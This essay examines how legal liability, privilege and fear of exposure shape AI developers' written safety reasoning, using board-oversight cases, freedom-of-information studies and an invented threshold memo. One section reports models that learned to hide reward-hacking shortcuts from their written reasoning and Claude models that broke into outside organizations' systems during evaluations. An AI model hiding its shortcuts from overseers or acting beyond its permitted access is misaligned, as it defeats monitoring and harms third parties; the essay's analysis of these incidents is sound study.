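The rule protects directors only from claims made on behalf of their own company, and it does not protect the company from lawsuits by outsiders such as the hospital or the state of California.

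### Blue Bell and Boeing

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it gives little protection to a board that never considered safety. Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight, usually named after the 1996 case *Caremark*. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Judges call this one of the hardest claims in corporate law to win, because the shareholder must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

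A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, killed three people in 2015 and forced the company to recall everything it sold. Managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. A shareholder used Delaware's inspection law to obtain company records and found no mention of the tests in the board's minutes. The directors met on January 29, 2014, days after two positive results from an outside laboratory, and the minutes record no discussion of listeria. Their only reference to food safety before the recall was a line in September noting that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

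The trial judge dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and managers who regularly briefed the board on operations, and the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that this system had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) held that the shareholder had adequately alleged that the board itself had no system. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems, although the company made only ice cream and depended on customers' trust.

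Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. They had obtained more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, inferred from the size of this production that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist". If the board had supervised airplane safety, some of those pages should have shown it. She did not need to find that Boeing had destroyed anything, a finding that would have brought separate penalties.

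The board's records mostly showed directors discussing matters other than safety. When they approved the MAX in August 2011, the minutes described market share and competition with Airbus, and three people who were present said that no director asked about the safety of fitting larger engines. The audit committee, which handled risk, never discussed the plane's safety between its development and its grounding. Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides describing safety as an "enduring value", but Zurn held that taglines were no substitute for rigorous oversight.

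Candid writing hurt the directors too. On March 15, 2019, days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins emailed a colleague to propose devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He later recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device company, every board meeting had begun with product quality and safety. Zurn cited the emails as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The proposal was damaging because the board had done nothing like it while Boeing was developing and selling the plane, though a cautious lawyer might conclude that Collins should have phoned instead. If he had sent the email in 2011 and the board had acted on it, Boeing's lawyers would have wanted to use it as leading evidence for the defense.

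A formal record can hurt a company just as much. In February 2019, Boeing's board formally resolved to delay any investigation of its own at least until the regulators finished theirs, unless it decided otherwise. By then the first crash had killed 189 people, and the press had reported that Boeing withheld information about the plane's software. The second crash came a few weeks after the resolution. Zurn counted the resolution as evidence that the board had ignored a warning.

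The directors won on one point. Boeing had let its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, retire with unvested stock worth about $38.6 million, and the shareholders said the board was buying his silence. Zurn dismissed this claim because nothing in the documents suggested that he had planned to turn against the board, and the directors could legitimately want to spare Boeing further bad publicity.

The lack of documents hurt the directors on oversight because the law required the board to act, and acting would have left documents behind. It helped them on the chief executive's pay because the shareholders needed evidence of a bad motive, and nobody had written one down. The lawyer who wants the threshold memo to leave out the rival is thinking about motive and may be right on that point, but it would be bad advice to leave out the test scores, the panel's discussion or the safeguards as well.

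Both rulings came early, when judges had to accept the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true, and neither case went to trial. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) read *Marchand* as a reason to document a board's deliberations and its responses to problems. The law firm Weil wrote in *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) that the Boeing case focused on what the board did not do, "or at least did not document doing".

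Shareholders might have a weaker claim against an AI developer's board than they had against Boeing's. Food and aircraft safety are heavily regulated, and Delaware judges are more willing to find bad faith when directors neglect a company's compliance with the law than when they misjudge a business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to attack its customers. A board committee responsible for cybersecurity had gone more than two years without reporting to the full board. The judge thought this was poor performance, but he saw no bad faith and no allegation that the directors had let the company break the law. As laws such as SB 53 turn safety promises into legal duties, shareholders of AI companies will find it easier to argue that their case resembles the one against Boeing's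 board.

### Delaware's 2025 inspection law

The shareholders in both cases based their complaints on company records they obtained before suing. In March 2025 Delaware limited what shareholders can get this way to nine kinds of formal record, including the minutes of board and committee meetings and any material given to directors in connection with an action they took. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that the list omits informal email, which shareholders had frequently requested. A shareholder who wants an unlisted record must now show a "compelling need" for it and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is essential. Collins's emails would be much harder to obtain today, at least until a suit survived dismissal and discovery began.

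The change helps a board whose minutes show it questioning managers about safety, though it would not have helped Blue Bell's board. According to Mondaq's *A Look Back at Key 2025 Changes to Delaware Corporation Law*, the company can require that everything it produces count as part of any later complaint. A judge deciding whether to dismiss the suit can then read the full minutes as well as the lines the shareholder chose to quote.

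A company that kept no minutes is worse off, because a judge can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". The legislature did not define the phrase. Wright (2025), a magistrate of the Court of Chancery, interpreted it in *Moran v. Unation, Inc* to mean documents that contain substantially the same information as minutes and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions. Robert Moran, a former chief executive of the events company Unation and its largest outside shareholder, wanted to investigate possible mismanagement. Unation had refused to give him basic records even while he ran the company, and Wright inferred that some of them probably did not exist. The magistrate ordered Unation to produce any document reflecting its board's deliberations, decisions or actions, wording that could include email.

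Unation never sent a lawyer to contest the case, so nobody argued for a narrower reading, and a company that defends itself may do better. Still, the ruling shows that keeping sparse records can hurt a company. A company can usually limit a shareholder to its minutes, but if it hasn't written any, it may have to hand over the informal messages in which its directors discussed the matter.

A single bland sentence in the minutes may be enough to avoid this result. The statute allows substitutes when a company has no minutes, but a developer whose minutes state that the directors "discussed and approved" a new threshold has them. Its shareholders would then need to show a compelling need for anything more. Managers also have a reason to keep the threshold memo away from the board, because shareholders can inspect it if the directors received it before voting. But directors who never saw the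 memo cannot use it to prove that they were informed, and a file of one-sentence approvals looks much like Blue Bell's.

### Evidence from medicine

These cases show how judges treat records once somebody has sued, but not whether candor makes people more or less likely to sue. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, where doctors and hospitals have long worried that admitting a mistake would lead to a claim.

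The University of Michigan Health System began a different policy in 2001. It investigated injuries to patients, told them what it had found, and apologized and offered compensation when it concluded that the care had been unreasonable. It defended care that it considered reasonable. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims before and after the program was fully in place, using data from 1995 to 2007. The average monthly rate of new claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim closed in just under a year, down from about 16 months, and liability costs fell by more than half.

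The study had no control group, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway. The Michigan health system was also unusual because it employed its doctors and ran its own insurer, so it could admit fault without negotiating with anybody else. A 2018 study by Kachalia and other colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programs with peers that did not. Trends in new claims and defense costs improved at some of the four, most other measures did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. Other hospitals can probably expect these more modest results.

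In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and W. Kip Viscusi studied state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Legislators hoped the laws would lead doctors to apologize more and patients to sue less. The researchers compared states with and without the laws as they took effect, using eight years of an insurer's claims data covering 90% of US doctors in one specialty. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The laws had no substantial effect among surgeons.

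A likely explanation is that an apology tells patients something they did not know. A patient often realizes that an operation has gone wrong, but may never learn of a missed diagnosis unless the doctor mentions it. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still use what it revealed to find other evidence. Michigan's results may have looked so different because it gave patients the same kind of news along with an explanation and, where it was at fault, an offer of money.

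Both studies are about what an organization tells an injured person, and neither measured the effect of writing reasons down. The threshold memo, by contrast, sits in a file that the hospital may never see. The Michigan study gives some reassurance to a developer that discovers a failure, tells the victims and pays them. Good records would make that easier by helping the company quickly work out whether it was at fault. The apology study suggests that writing the threshold memo would be risky even if a rule barred it from the courtroom, because anybody who read it could look for the same facts elsewhere.

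### What the threshold memo needs

The manager could improve the memo a good deal without removing anything true. It already reports both test scores and explains the noise. It should also list the options the company considered, including monitoring and a limited release, and explain why management rejected some of them. It should include the panel's reasons for clearing the model and the evidence the panel read. The rival's launch can stay, to explain what a delay would cost, which is how the Hand formula treats it.

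The evaluator's objection is the most dangerous part of the memo because nobody has answered it. A lawyer for the hospital could read it aloud and ask the manager what the company did next. A good answer would be that management agreed the test was too small, put a named person in charge of building a 500-task version within three months, and paid for monitoring in the meantime. If the memo recorded this response, the objection would be evidence that staff could raise problems and that managers acted on them.

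The company then has to keep the promise. If nobody has built the test after three months, the memo proves that management knew about the weakness, knew how to fix it and failed to do so. That would be worse for the company than the manager's original version, and a second memo explaining the delay would help only if the reason was good.

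## Does fear of exposure make people write less candidly?

The advice to answer the evaluator's objection in the memo assumes that the evaluator will write the objection down and that the manager will still write frankly. Both know that an opposing lawyer may one day read the memo, and both have probably heard what happened to Greg Brockman's private notes. A chilling effect occurs when fear of the consequences makes people say or write less than they otherwise would. The term covers several kinds of behavior, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

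### Four kinds of chilling

The manager could write less and leave the rival out of the memo, and the evaluator might drop the objection after a private conversation.

The manager could also refer to the rival in terms too vague for anyone to quote, such as "market conditions", which would be accurate but would not interest a jury. General Motors once gave staff a list of words to avoid when writing about safety problems.

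A manager who wanted colleagues to know all the reasons for a decision could explain them aloud instead of writing them down. The people in the room would learn as much as they would from a full memo, but whoever handled the next release would have to find those people and rely on their memory.

Finally, the company could avoid finding out whether the model is over the 20% limit. On the 500-task test that the evaluator wants, a score of 24% would be more than two standard errors above the limit, and management could no longer attribute the excess to noise. With the 50-task test, managers can truthfully say they did not know, so a lawyer worried about punitive damages might see some advantage in keeping it.

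This last response, avoiding a test, does the most damage to safety, because nobody can recover the result of a test that the company never ran. A successor who reads "market conditions" can at least ask what the phrase meant, and somebody who was at the meeting may still work for the company. Avoiding a test is also the hardest response to detect afterwards, because the company's files look much like those of a company that never thought of the test.

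Fear of blame can also make people write more. An evaluator who expects an accident has good reason to email an objection and keep a copy as proof of the warning. The same lawsuit risk could lead managers to write less and evaluators to write more, and a study that averaged over all staff might find no change.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner explained why avoiding knowledge can be a sensible choice for a chemical company. A person who blames an illness on a chemical has the burden of proving that it can cause that illness and that it did so in his or her case. This usually takes long and expensive studies, which the manufacturer is in the best position to run. If the manufacturer doesn't run them, often nobody does, and the claimant loses for lack of evidence.

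A manufacturer that runs the study and finds that its chemical is harmful has paid for its opponents' strongest evidence. Finding that the chemical is safe helps it little in court, because it would probably have won without the study. Wagner proposed easing the claimant's burden of proving causation when the manufacturer had not done basic safety tests, so that manufacturers could no longer use ignorance as a defense.

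Regulation can have the same effect as lawsuits. Wagner (2004) argued that environmental law mostly fails to require companies to assess the harm they may cause, and then penalizes those that do by regulating them more. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) proposed that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

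In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that 78% of the chemicals produced in the largest volumes lacked even minimal toxicity information. That fits Wagner's argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies skipped the tests because they cost money and no law required them. Distinguishing the two would take evidence of managers' reasons, which a company that avoids knowledge for legal reasons is unlikely to write down.

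The argument applies less well to an AI model's hacking skills. A cancer study can take decades, while a hacking test takes days, and outside evaluators can run one too once the model is public. If a developer skips a test that its own framework promises, its opponents can also cite the broken promise. The argument fits better where only the developer can look and nobody there is required to find anything, such as in the logs of unreleased models or of AI agents working inside the company.

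### A candid memo as an investment

If the company already has its test results, does it benefit from letting the manager write candidly? An invented calculation shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose the company has a 2% chance of a serious accident over the next few years. A candid memo would reduce that chance to 1.5% by helping later staff avoid repeating mistakes. An accident would do $500 million of harm in total, so the memo would prevent 0.5% of $500 million, or $2.5 million, of expected harm.

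The memo has a legal cost only if the accident happens anyway. Suppose it would then add an average of $60 million to what the company pays, allowing for the chance that nobody sues or finds the memo. If the accident has a 1.5% chance of happening anyway, the expected legal cost is $900,000.

If the company bore the whole cost of an accident, the memo would save it an expected $2.5 million and cost it $900,000, so the company should have the manager write it. But much of the harm would fall on hospitals, their patients and their insurers. If the company bore only 20% of the harm, the memo would save it an expected $500,000 and still cost it $900,000. A company that cared only about its own money would then tell the manager not to write the memo, even though it would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm.

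In general, a memo benefits the company financially if s × Δp × H is greater than p × M. H is the total harm from an accident, s is the share of that harm the company would bear without the memo, Δp is the reduction in the chance of an accident, p is the remaining chance of an accident, and M is the extra amount the company would pay after an accident because of the memo. With these figures, the company breaks even when s is 36%.

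The legal cost to society as a whole is also less than $60 million, because most of that money would go from the company to the people suing it, and only the lawyers' fees would be a loss.

All of these inputs are guesses, and the reduction in risk is the least certain. If nobody read the memo, it would prevent no accidents, and the company would be right to worry only about the lawsuit. The formula is still useful for thinking about reform. Abolishing liability would remove M, but it would also shrink s, and with it the company's financial reason to prevent accidents. A rule that made the company pay the same amount whatever was in its files would remove M without changing s.

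The manager usually has less incentive to be candid than the company does. The manager would have to explain the line about the rival under oath, while the accident it might prevent would probably happen when someone else was in charge.

### Freedom of information in Britain and Sweden

Britain's Freedom of Information Act provides a rough test of whether fear of exposure makes people write less candidly. Since 2005 it has let anyone ask a public body for its records, and ministers have complained ever since that it discourages frank advice.

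Researchers at University College London's Constitution Unit studied the Act's effects on central government, local councils and Parliament. In October 2015 Robert Hazell, a professor there, described the results to Lord Burns, who was chairing an official review of the Act. The UK government's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL* (2015) records that the unit had asked 100 people about chilling for its study of central government, and 20 more in work for the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act. Hazell distinguished between less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers and a poorer official record.

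Ministers strongly believed in a chilling effect. Officials were more relaxed, because they recognized that nobody was likely to request any particular piece of advice. Hazell found no strong evidence that the Act directly caused a chilling effect. Record-keeping had declined for several reasons, including tighter resources and the move to electronic files.

The officials made a version of the calculation above and judged exposure unlikely. But some of those Hazell interviewed at the time were thinking particularly about one case, an order by the Information Commissioner to release Cabinet minutes on the Iraq war. One memorable exposure could change what people write more than the actual odds do, and Brockman's notes may have that effect on AI developers.

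Ben Worthy, another researcher on the project, also told Lord Burns that he had found no conclusive evidence of a chilling effect and that working "off the paper" did not seem to be systematic, according to the UK government's *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Dr Ben Worthy*. He pointed to fear of leaks, the use of email and the role of political advisers as other causes of change. According to a summary of his work for REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, his ten-year review with Hazell also found little evidence for the critics' claims.

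These findings are only partly reassuring. Interviewers asked people what they had avoided writing, which is awkward for an official to admit. A minister who dislikes the Act, on the other hand, has a motive to exaggerate the damage. Nobody could also compare the files with those Britain would have produced without the Act.

The concern has since shifted to private communication channels. *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (Worthy, 2025) warned that they could undermine the Act's benefits. An article on PoliticsHome called the chilling effect hard to trace, but reported signs that officials keep better records because of the Act while politicians move away from official ones. Several ministers used private email for government business, and senior politicians' WhatsApp messages from the Covid pandemic disappeared. This difference would make sense if officials expect good records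 to protect them and ministers expect the records to embarrass them. The manager and the evaluator may differ in the same way.

Sweden has had a public right to official documents since 1766, so its officials have had longer than any others to adapt to one. A 2009 book, *Freedom of Information: Open Access, Empty Archives?*, linked the phrase "empty archives" to Sweden. In it, the historians Kjell Östberg and Fredrik Eriksson argued that openness had discouraged politicians and officials from leaving full records. The Euromedia Research Group notes reported cases in which Swedish officials left decisions undocumented to escape scrutiny.

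Swedish archivists have described a milder problem. Officials occasionally failed to put things in writing, but more often they wrote a document and didn't register it, which makes it hard to request because outsiders don't know it exists. None of the archivists thought this happened often enough to be a major problem. An unregistered document is less of a loss than an unwritten one, since colleagues may still have a copy. Historians are likely to notice gaps that archivists accept, because they look for the reasons behind decisions, and even an orderly archive can lack those.

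### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers better evidence because researchers can compare what its members said before and after they knew the public would read the transcripts. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Most members believed that staff then erased the tapes, but the Federal Reserve had kept typed transcripts since the 1970s. This came out in 1993 under pressure from Congress. Woolley and Gardner's *The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation* reports that the committee began releasing transcripts in 1994 and announced that it would also release those of its earlier, secret meetings. Transcripts are released about five years after each meeting.

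Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether Greenspan was right about disagreement. Their model assumes that members care how outsiders judge their ability, which can make public disagreement risky. They used the transcripts to identify which members had spoken against the chair's interest rate proposal, whether or not they later voted against it. After the change, members became less likely to voice dissent.

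Ellen Meade earlier calculated that, between 1989 and 1997, members disagreed with the chair in about 30% of cases in discussion but in only about 7.5% of formal votes, so votes alone would have missed most of the disagreement.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) studied the same change by using software to sort the words in transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, into topics. They expected publication to have two opposing effects. It might make members prepare more carefully, which the researchers call discipline, or make them avoid standing out, which they call conformity. Both effects should be stronger among newer members, who had reputations to build. Comparing newer and experienced members before and after 1993 therefore helps to separate the effect of publication from other changes at the time.

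They found both effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the debate and spoke more like Greenspan. The researchers measured a member's influence by checking whether others later talked about the topics that member had raised. Newer members became more influential after publication, which suggests that the discipline effect was larger.

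A threshold memo could become longer and better researched but less candid. A manager who expected outsiders to read it might add more test results and a careful explanation of the standard error, but leave out any mention of the rival or the evaluator's objection.

Voting figures in Calomiris (2020) suggest that publication was not the only cause of the changes at the Federal Reserve. The committee includes governors, who work with the chair in Washington, and the presidents of regional Reserve Banks. From 1957 to 2013 the governors cast 208 dissenting votes and the presidents 241, but from 1994 to 2013 the presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents. The governors' rate therefore fell from about 5.5 a year before 1994 to 0.2 a year afterwards, while the presidents' rate fell only from about 4.6 to 3.6.

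Both groups appear in the same transcripts, so exposure alone cannot explain why only the governors nearly stopped dissenting. Calomiris suggests that members now negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, which would be easier for the governors because they share a building. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) also finds widespread disagreement behind the committee's united front and points to the chair's unusual power. If publication encouraged this private bargaining, the governors moved their candid disagreements into conversations that do not show up in the votes or transcripts.

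### What interviews, word counts and votes can measure

The British and American findings look inconsistent mostly because the researchers measured different things. Interviews show what people believe about their own and their colleagues' behavior. Of these methods, only interviews can detect a decision to phone instead of write, but they depend on the interviewees' memory and honesty.

Word counts measure how much people said and in what style. They can show that statements got shorter or covered fewer topics, but they don't distinguish a frank paragraph from an evasive one of the same length. The newer members who read out more figures after 1993 might even look more candid by a simple count.

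Dissent rates are a better measure of candor because disagreeing with the chair takes some nerve. But the rates also fall when members really agree or settle their differences before the meeting. None of these methods would reveal that a committee had never asked its staff to study an unwelcome question.

The settings also differ from an AI developer's. Federal Reserve officials knew that the public would read their words in about five years, and they risked embarrassment rather than damages. The manager faces a small chance of exposure, but the damages could be enormous. The committee's meetings were also taped, so its members could not avoid leaving a record. The manager can talk to colleagues in person instead of writing, so the Federal Reserve studies may well understate how much people hold back when they have that choice.

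### Direct evidence from AI developers

Some AI staff have spoken publicly about fear of retaliation. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. The letter is direct testimony about chilled speech to outsiders, but it is little evidence of how candidly staff write memos to colleagues, which the agreements allowed.

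Evidence in the US government's search monopoly case showed that Google had trained staff to avoid certain words in writing, but these were words about competition law, such as "market share". In cybersecurity, people who investigate break-ins have said in interviews that lawyers discourage written reports. Both examples make it plausible that AI safety staff would receive similar advice, but neither shows that they do.

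Developers' own disclosures are evidence against the idea that fear of exposure makes people write less candidly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Developers generally try to avoid this, because they read the reasoning to check what a model is doing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quoted the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning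 stayed roughly constant.

The result resembles a chilling effect. The researchers could measure it far better than anyone has measured one in people, because they could check the model's solutions separately from its stated reasons. But the result doesn't show that managers respond to lawsuits the way a model responds to training.

The disclosure is encouraging evidence of Google's candor, but Google risked little by making it. The run was small and was not part of any production model, nobody was hurt, and a hospital's lawyers would find it hard to use the disclosure. The result also supported Google's existing policy against penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

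Anthropic took a bigger risk when it reported a similar mistake, because that one affected models it had released. A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the system that scored the model during training, and it also affected two other models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* used the admission to criticize the company but encouraged it to keep disclosing such mistakes. An executive could reasonably read that article as a reason to publish less next time.

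### Anthropic's security incidents

Anthropic's account of its security incidents is stronger evidence because the incidents had real victims and the company had to search for evidence of them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic responded by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts from its own tests. On July 30, it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations.

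A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lawyers usually prefer that their clients not use the word "failure" to describe their own conduct.

The search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, reports that staff found it in August in another set of transcripts, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

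A company following Wagner's logic would have stopped after the first search, or never begun it. Only Anthropic could have searched most of those transcripts, and each new incident could bring another claimant. The admission also brought Anthropic bad press. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported the seven-month delay in its subheading.

Anthropic's disclosure can also be read less generously. Anthropic began looking only after a competitor's disclosure had made the question hard to avoid. The organizations that Claude had attacked might have found traces in their logs, and METR was about to receive transcripts. When other people are likely to discover a fact, publishing it first is often good legal strategy. A company might do that and still keep its managers' doubts out of writing.

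However, Anthropic kept disclosing after the legal risk had become concrete. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared on October 9, nine days after news that the FTC was investigating the company. It describes milder misbehavior, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, saying this was to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and to respect their requests.

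Readers of that post know roughly what it leaves out, but they can't know about omissions that a company doesn't mention. A published account also doesn't show how freely staff wrote to one another beforehand, since a communications team can turn a guarded internal file into a frank-sounding post, or a frank file into a bland one. The Google and Anthropic disclosures refute the claim that fear of exposure always silences AI developers, but they can't show how much more the companies would have written without that fear.

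Outside review helps only if the reviewer can see more than the company's own account. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, and METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. If staff had left a doubt out of that version because they feared a lawsuit, the reviewers would not have seen it.

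## How far does legal privilege protect safety reasoning?

The manager could write more freely if the company could keep the threshold memo out of court. Privilege is a lawyer's main tool for this, and a cautious company might send every safety decision through its legal department, hoping to make the whole file privileged. This works well for legal questions but badly for test results, engineering judgments and commercial motives, which make up nearly all of the memo.

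### Upjohn and Hickman

US law offers two separate protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares because they expect litigation.

The leading case on privilege for companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In the 1970s, the drug maker Upjohn learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to get business. Its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire about the payments, and the US tax authority demanded the answers. A lower court limited the privilege to senior people who would act on the lawyer's advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the facts that a company's lawyer needs.

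The evaluator can therefore have a privileged conversation with the company's lawyers about the hacking test. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can later give it up without asking the evaluator.

The Court also held that privilege does not cover the underlying facts, even if someone has put them in a letter to a lawyer. An opponent can't ask employees what they told the lawyer, but can ask them what happened.

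*Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) established work-product protection. After a tugboat sank and five of its nine crew drowned, the owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors. A lawyer for one victim's family demanded the results. The Supreme Court refused, because the family's lawyer could interview the same survivors. Under the modern federal rule, an opponent can obtain work product by showing a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyer's own opinions and theories.

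*Warner v. Gilbarco*, a 2026 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, shows how both protections operate inside a company. Sohyon Warner, who was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, wanted two internal investigation reports, one by the company's compliance counsel and one by a compliance investigator. The judge read them privately, decided that the company had prepared them because it expected litigation, and let it withhold them. The judge also refused Warner's fallback request for only the factual accounts in the reports, but pointed out that Warner had received the names of everyone interviewed and could have questioned them under oath.

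### The threshold memo, line by line

The memo as the manager first wrote it has no protection. No lawyer asked for it or received it, and nobody expected a lawsuit from the hospital. A general sense that powerful models attract lawsuits would not make the memo work product.

Suppose instead that the manager sends the memo to the company's general counsel and adds a paragraph asking whether dropping the threshold would break a promise to customers.

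The two test scores are facts. They also appear in the evaluation report, which the hospital can request, and the evaluator can testify about them.

The explanation of the noise is a statistical judgment that the company needed to decide on the release. If the lawyer needed it too, the company could argue that the copy in this memo is privileged. That argument would not protect the same explanation in an email to the expert panel.

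The manager has a good legal reason to mention the rival, because a lawyer can't say whether the company's announcement would mislead anyone without knowing the real reasons for the change. That strengthens the line's claim to privilege, but the hospital's lawyers could still ask the manager under oath whether the rival's launch affected the decision.

The evaluator wrote the objection to management, about a test, so it is not privileged. Management's promise to build a bigger test is not privileged either. Attaching either one to a message to the general counsel would not change that.

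The new paragraph with the question about the promise to customers is privileged, and so is the lawyer's answer. The company would probably have to black out those passages and hand over the rest.

Courts disagree about when privilege covers a document written for both legal and business purposes. Many federal courts ask whether legal advice was its primary purpose. In a 2014 case about an internal investigation at the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., asked only whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes". The federal appeals court for California and neighboring states chose the primary purpose test in 2021, but left open whether the looser 2014 test might apply in close cases. The Supreme Court took up the question, heard arguments in January 2023 and dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it. California's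 own courts look first at the dominant purpose of the relationship between the lawyer and the client.

The threshold memo would probably fail the primary purpose test, because its main purpose was to justify a release decision. It might pass the Washington test if it contained a serious legal question. The manager cannot yet know which test will apply, because that depends on where the hospital sues.

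### Copying in a lawyer or hiring one

Copying a lawyer on a message doesn't make it a request for legal advice. Authors and news publishers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York sought its internal messages about Library Genesis, a website of pirated books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's claims of confidentiality for most of the disputed Slack messages and emails in October 2025. In-house lawyers were on a Slack channel first called "excise-libgen". Wang still found most of its messages "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*.

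A company can go further and have a law firm commission the whole review. The bank Capital One tried this after a hacker took the data of about 100 million Americans in 2019. It already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, for help with such incidents. After discovering the breach, the bank hired a law firm, and the three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work on the same terms but report to the lawyers.

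In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to customers who had sued the bank, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The bank expected lawsuits by the time Mandiant wrote the report. That did not protect the report, because the bank would have needed a very similar one for its business even if nobody had sued. Capital One had first paid Mandiant from a budget for business expenses. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

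This reasoning is awkward for AI developers that commit to investigating their failures. If a company's safety framework promises a written review of every serious incident, that promise is good evidence that the company would have written the review even without a lawsuit. The firmer the commitment, the harder it is to argue that the company investigated an incident because of a lawsuit.

Running two investigations can work better. After a 2013 breach at the retailer Target, one Verizon team investigated for ordinary business purposes while another helped Target's lawyers prepare for litigation. In 2015, a federal judge in Minnesota protected most of the material from the lawyers' investigation. But Target had to pay for both investigations, and this arrangement gives staff a reason to put their frankest analysis in the lawyers' file, which engineers don't see.

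### What lawyers do to keep the privilege

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers and the forensic investigators who work out how an intruder got in.

They found that lawyers often run the response to a breach with privilege in mind. Lawyers may tell investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations for improving the client's defenses. They also restrict direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff, and limit who in the company can see the findings. Some prefer investigators who have never worked with the client, so that the work looks less like normal business. Those investigators then have to learn an unfamiliar network during an emergency.

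A lawyer would reasonably worry about recommendations because they make a report look like ordinary business advice, which weakens the claim to privilege, and because a recommendation the company ignores can become evidence of negligence. In the invented example, a cautious lawyer would most like to delete "build a 500-task test", which is also the sentence the next release team would most need.

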